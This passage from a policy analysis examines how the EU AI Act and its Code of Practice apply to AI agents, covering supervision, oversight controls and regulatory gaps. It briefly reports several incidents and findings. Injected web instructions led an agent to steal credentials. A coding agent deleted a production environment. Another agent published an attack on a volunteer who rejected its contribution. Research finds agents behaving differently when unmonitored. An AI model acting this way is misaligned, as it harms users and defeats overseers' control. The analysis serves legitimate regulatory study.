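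Once the employer becomes the provider, the maker is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the employer. The EU's Digital Omnibus spells out this duty. Where relevant, the maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. Gardhouse and colleagues think these requirements partly address the problem that firms at the top of the value chain cannot foresee every use.

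However, the duty does not apply if the maker "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A similar statement keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category, so a maker that drafts its exclusion well can avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. The employer then takes on a provider's duties without a right under this paragraph to the documents it needs. The amendment is therefore least useful for general agents, because their makers have the strongest reason to write such an exclusion.

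The employer could try to rely on the written agreement in Article 25(4), which has no matching exemption. But on Schnurr's reading, that paragraph binds only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and a maker that has excluded hiring never agreed to one. This outcome is reasonably defensible, because a customer who ignores a clear prohibition has chosen the risk, and a firm should not have to support a use it forbade. The employer should either get the maker's agreement first or buy a tool made for recruitment. The Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules, so none of this applies to hiring yet.

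### Who supervises whom

According to Gilmurray's summary of the report, which authority supervises an agent depends mainly on whether the same company made the agent and its model. The Omnibus kept this principle but rewrote much of Article 75, which divides powers between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office.

| Agent | The report's reading in 2025 | Article 75 since the Digital Omnibus |
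|---|---|---|
| Non-high-risk agent on another firm's model | National authority | National authority |
| High-risk agent on another firm's model | National authority, in cooperation with the AI Office | National authority, with a duty to cooperate in some cases |
| Agent on its maker's own model | AI Office, whatever the level of risk | AI Office alone, with exceptions |

Little has changed for the office assistant. A national authority supervises the maker and the employer, while the AI Office supervises the model company. Article 75(2), which the Omnibus did not change, applies to GPAI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. National authorities that suspect such a system breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office. This duty could cover the office assistant but not an agent that can only screen applicants, so the GPAI-system label has a practical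 effect. A national authority investigating a high-risk system can also ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model if it cannot obtain that information itself.

The larger change is that the AI Office now has exclusive competence over agents when the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, provide both the model and the agent. But national authorities keep competence over agents related to products under the safety legislation in Annex I, agents for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. The report's statement that the AI Office would lead whether or not an agent was high-risk is therefore now too broad. The AI Office has also gained exclusive competence over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, even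 if the model comes from another company.

This competence extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. If the model company sold its own office assistant, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the employer, even though both might be investigating the same ranking of applicants. It is unclear which authority would be in charge if the employer then became the provider under Article 25, because the amended article has no specific rule for this case. The model company would still have developed the system, which suggests the AI Office, but the employer would be its legal provider, which suggests the national authority.

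The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, make their commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An agent that ranks applicants could keep doing so every day during that long wait, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the division of authority could hinder timely intervention. Putting a company's model and agent under one supervisor should reduce the delay for the largest AI companies, but not for the office assistant, because its maker and model company still answer to different authorities.

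## Whether the Act is adequate for agents, and what the AI Office was asked to clarify

Even when it is clear which rules apply to an agent and who enforces them, a company still has to make the agent safe by testing it, monitoring it and stopping it when something goes wrong. Oueslati and Staes-Polet proposed measures for each of these tasks, but according to Gilmurray's summary of their report, they also doubted that the available tools were good enough.

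### The practical gaps in the 2025 report

Testing was the most basic problem. Agents were new, the industry had few agreed ways to test them, and a developer could tune a product to score well on a benchmark without making it safer. Tests designed for a specific product are harder to game, but they need skilled people, and the report assigns this work to the system provider. The recruitment software firm would have to find specialists to attack its own agent, probably with a much smaller budget than the model company's.

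The technical controls had weaknesses too. A filter that follows an agent's reasoning over many steps is hard to build. A shutdown mechanism can trigger so easily that the agent becomes useless, or too late to serve its purpose. Oueslati and Staes-Polet thought agents would probably need more graduated controls than an off switch.

Logs create a conflict between oversight and privacy. If an agent handles someone's email, calendar and bank account, a full record of its work is close to a surveillance file. A model provider may therefore promise to log very little. Users might welcome that, but investigators would have almost nothing to examine after an accident. The report mentions two possible remedies, data trusts, in which an independent body holds the records, and access rules that let only certain people see certain logs. Both seem better than logging less because they preserve the records.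 The report also raises the danger that an agent could learn to imitate human patterns of activity to avoid detection, and neither remedy would help much against that.

Human reviewers are the last safeguard, but they get tired. Someone who sees hundreds of requests a day may start approving them unread (alert fatigue) or trust the agent's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). Adding checkpoints slows the agent and makes the fatigue worse, but removing them lets more dangerous actions through. Simple triggers, such as the number of calls an agent has made to other programs, can also miss subtle risks. A recruiter who approves 300 of a recruitment agent's rejections in a morning isn't really overseeing it, even with training in AI literacy.

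### What the report asked for

Gilmurray describes a general call for guidance, not a list of questions to the AI Office. Oueslati and Staes-Polet wanted regulatory guidance and practical experience to settle the disputes over classification and excluded uses. They also wanted better technical methods for evaluating, monitoring and controlling agents, and standards that explain what meaningful human oversight requires. They raised the possibility of the European Commission updating Annex III.

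The Future Society concluded that the standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Later developments partly support this. The January 2026 drafts do not use "agent" as a category, although under the risk management draft providers are to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. Security researchers published detailed classifications of attacks on agents too late for use in drafting the cybersecurity standard. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

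Even a finished standard may leave a provider unsure whether its system is accurate enough to sell. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the relevant standard offers accuracy metrics and general methods but no minimum accuracy for sale. The recruitment software firm would know how to measure its agent's errors but not how many are acceptable.

### The questions of 2026

A more specific set of requests came in May 2026, from Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They addressed the AI Office on behalf of providers of models with systemic risk, whose duties already apply, and asked it to clarify three issues:

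- What must a provider's risk assessment cover when it considers the "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents?
- What does an adequate set of measures against loss of control look like for agents?
- How should providers deal with risks that arise only from interactions between agents, and are model providers responsible for them at all?

They wanted the standards bodies to answer three other questions, for providers of high-risk systems:

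- How can a provider meet the human oversight requirements when the agent is autonomous?
- What is appropriate data management for an agent that keeps collecting personal data in changing contexts?
- How do accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks that have no clear right answer?

Answers from the AI Office would have practical force because signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, agree to interpret it in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting also asked the AI Office to supplement the chapter continuously as technology develops, and suggested a review about every two years. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 model providers have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused.

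### What the Code of Practice already says

The Code partly answers the question about foreseeable use. Signatories recognise that risk assessment should include the software into which others may build the model, as far as signatories can reasonably foresee it. They must also test the model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those in its expected use. Expected use includes integrations they are planning or considering, and integrations already common for similar models if they know about them and cannot rule out the same use.

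For the office assistant, the model company should therefore test its model with access to email, files and a calendar. It is less clear how hard the company must look for unusual products. Part of the duty depends on what the company knows, so a company that asks its customers few questions might have less to test. The Code's requirement to monitor models after release limits this problem, but the AI Office could reduce it further by stating what a company must do to find out about such products.

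Signatories must also update their reports to the AI Office if a model gains new tools or its integrations change materially. They must generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This weakens, at least for models, the complaint by Gardhouse and colleagues that the Act relies largely on reports made before release.

The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it is less clear about how to address this risk. Each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and must hold back a model that fails them. The Code gives examples of safeguards but makes none of them mandatory. They include gradual release, tools that other companies can use to reduce risk, and defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards. For groups of agents, they include identifiers,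 communication protocols and incident monitoring.

This flexibility makes sense because a fixed list from July 2025 would already look outdated. But two companies with similar models could choose very different safeguards and both say they complied. The AI Office could set a minimum for agents, such as a tested way for the system provider to interrupt the model, without prescribing how to build it.

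The Code gives the least guidance on harm between agents. It lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, so providers have to consider them, but it does not explain how to reduce them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude and raised margins at drivers' expense. Nugteren points to Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

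The same problem could arise less visibly in hiring. Suppose thousands of applicants use agents to write their applications, and those agents learn what the recruitment agent rewards. Each agent does what its user wants, but the ranking of applicants gradually stops measuring anything useful. A firm that runs all the agents can test them together and restrict what they exchange. When the agents belong to different firms, nobody sees both sides, and it would be hard to justify holding a model provider responsible for an interaction it cannot observe.

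### Five places where the Act may fall short

The European Commission has a reasonable case for leaving the definitions alone. A law that doesn't mention agents doesn't go out of date whenever engineers change how they build them. The Commission can point to prohibitions, transparency rules and model-level duties that already apply, and the AI Office has invited tenders for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. It also makes sense for the Commission to call its views preliminary while the technology is changing quickly.

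Oueslati and Staes-Polet accepted most of this in 2025. They considered the Act's division of duties a promising framework, provided that guidance filled the gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act covers agents in principle, but they argue that the problem is its "fit" and analyse five challenges to support this.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but accuracy can only be measured against a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there is no agreed answer about which family should come first. Consistency adds little, because evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness suits agents better, although Article 15 mainly covers resistance to technical faults. This criticism is convincing for open-ended work but weaker for the recruitment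 agent, because the software firm can at least check whether two equivalent CVs receive the same rank.

**Misuse.** Instructions that attackers hid in a web page led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login credentials and code. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 15 lists older kinds of attack, such as corrupted training data, but not manipulation of an agent through what it reads. This objection goes too far, because the article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use or outputs, as hidden instructions do. The harder case is an attacker who steers an agent through many harmless-looking steps.

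**Privacy.** Article 10 governs the data sets that providers use to train, validate and test a system. Even if nothing is wrong with that data, an assistant can properly use someone's medical history to book an appointment and then improperly mention it in an email to their employer. This is a gap in the Act, but it is smaller in EU law as a whole because data protection law still applies, and the Act leaves most of this subject to it.

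**Equity.** The Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, but they must delete it afterwards. This works for a single check before launch, but if an agent's decisions change as it learns, the provider needs to repeat the check and may need the data again. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that agents will mostly benefit people with money and digital skills, and they find that the Act's provisions on access are largely voluntary. Their concern is fair, but it is a lot to expect a law modelled on product safety to address it.

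**Oversight.** Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". If an agent has already sent a payment or published a document, there may be no safe state to return to. An automatic shutdown also needs a trigger that somebody has thought of in advance. A provider can deal with much of this by requiring approval before any irreversible action. Gardhouse and colleagues recognise that such oversight is costly and reduces the autonomy customers are paying for. In high-risk uses, compliance may require accepting both drawbacks.

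Considered individually, most of these problems look like ones the standards bodies could address. The performance problem is the hardest to fix through standards, because no standard can define the right answer when people disagree about what the agent should have done.

### Agents that change after assessment

Better standards would not answer the objection that product rules are the wrong model for agents. Product rules work well when a company can assess a finished object before sale and the object then changes little, but an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has later. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point in their wider lessons from the Act, and argue that regulators should pay more attention to the environments in which agents work. They also want to draw on contract law, tort law (which compensates people for harm) and financial regulation.

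They compare the Act with recent laws in California and New York, which impose extra duties based on the developer's characteristics. This avoids some arguments about an agent's intended purpose, but both laws focus on large developers and could miss a capable agent from a small one. The EU Act does cover a small firm that sells an agent for use in hiring.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* puts the structural criticism in precise legal terms, concluding that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Behavioural drift means that an agent starts to act differently during use, for example because it has accumulated memories or adjusted to feedback. The Act allows changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, but an unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment.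 If the provider can't trace the drift, it can't tell which kind of change has occurred.

According to a co-author's summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a provider would instead need a limited catalogue of tools, memory that investigators can replay, and automatic comparison of the agent's behaviour with that of the version that passed the assessment. For the recruitment agent, the software firm could rerun the same test applications every week and investigate any change in the rankings. This would give the firm evidence that the agent still resembles the one it assessed, though it would not catch every change.

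The finding applies only to adaptive agents whose drift nobody can trace, and the main high-risk requirements do not apply yet. If the Act keeps an agent from being used in hiring because its provider cannot explain how its behaviour has changed, the product rules are arguably working as intended. The danger is that nobody will notice a non-compliant agent, since most providers assess their own systems and the Act does not generally require a regulator's approval before sale.

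### Evidence from incidents and research

Agents have already caused damage. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, which led to a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026 a volunteer on a software project rejected a contribution from an agent using the OpenClaw software, and the agent then wrote and published an attack on the volunteer.

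These incidents are good evidence that agents can fail by doing things their users did not intend, but weaker evidence about Chapter III, whose main requirements were not yet in force. Neither writing code nor contributing to a software project would normally make an agent high-risk, so better standards for high-risk systems would not have applied to either case. If serious incidents keep occurring mostly outside the Annex III areas, the duties on model providers will matter more than the high-risk rules, and the questions the AI Office has not answered will become more pressing.

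Gardhouse and colleagues cite work relevant to the question about loss of control, which indicates that agents can appear to follow a user's instructions when they expect to be monitored but behave differently otherwise. That weakens any oversight plan that relies only on monitoring. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the generative model. An agent that behaved differently when unobserved would then lack the access it needed to do the most damage.

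Testing agents one at a time has a similar weakness. Collusion like that of the German pricing algorithms needs at least two parties, so a test of a single agent could miss it. The Code requires testing to match a model's expected use, which could already be read to include group tests where a provider expects customers to deploy agents together. The AI Office could explicitly confirm this reading.

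The AI Office would need enough staff to do this well. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and that only two of its six units deal with the rules relevant to agents. METR, a research organisation that mainly evaluates the agentic risks of advanced models, had 30 staff for that task alone. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Pay is an obstacle to hiring. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn roughly $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce.
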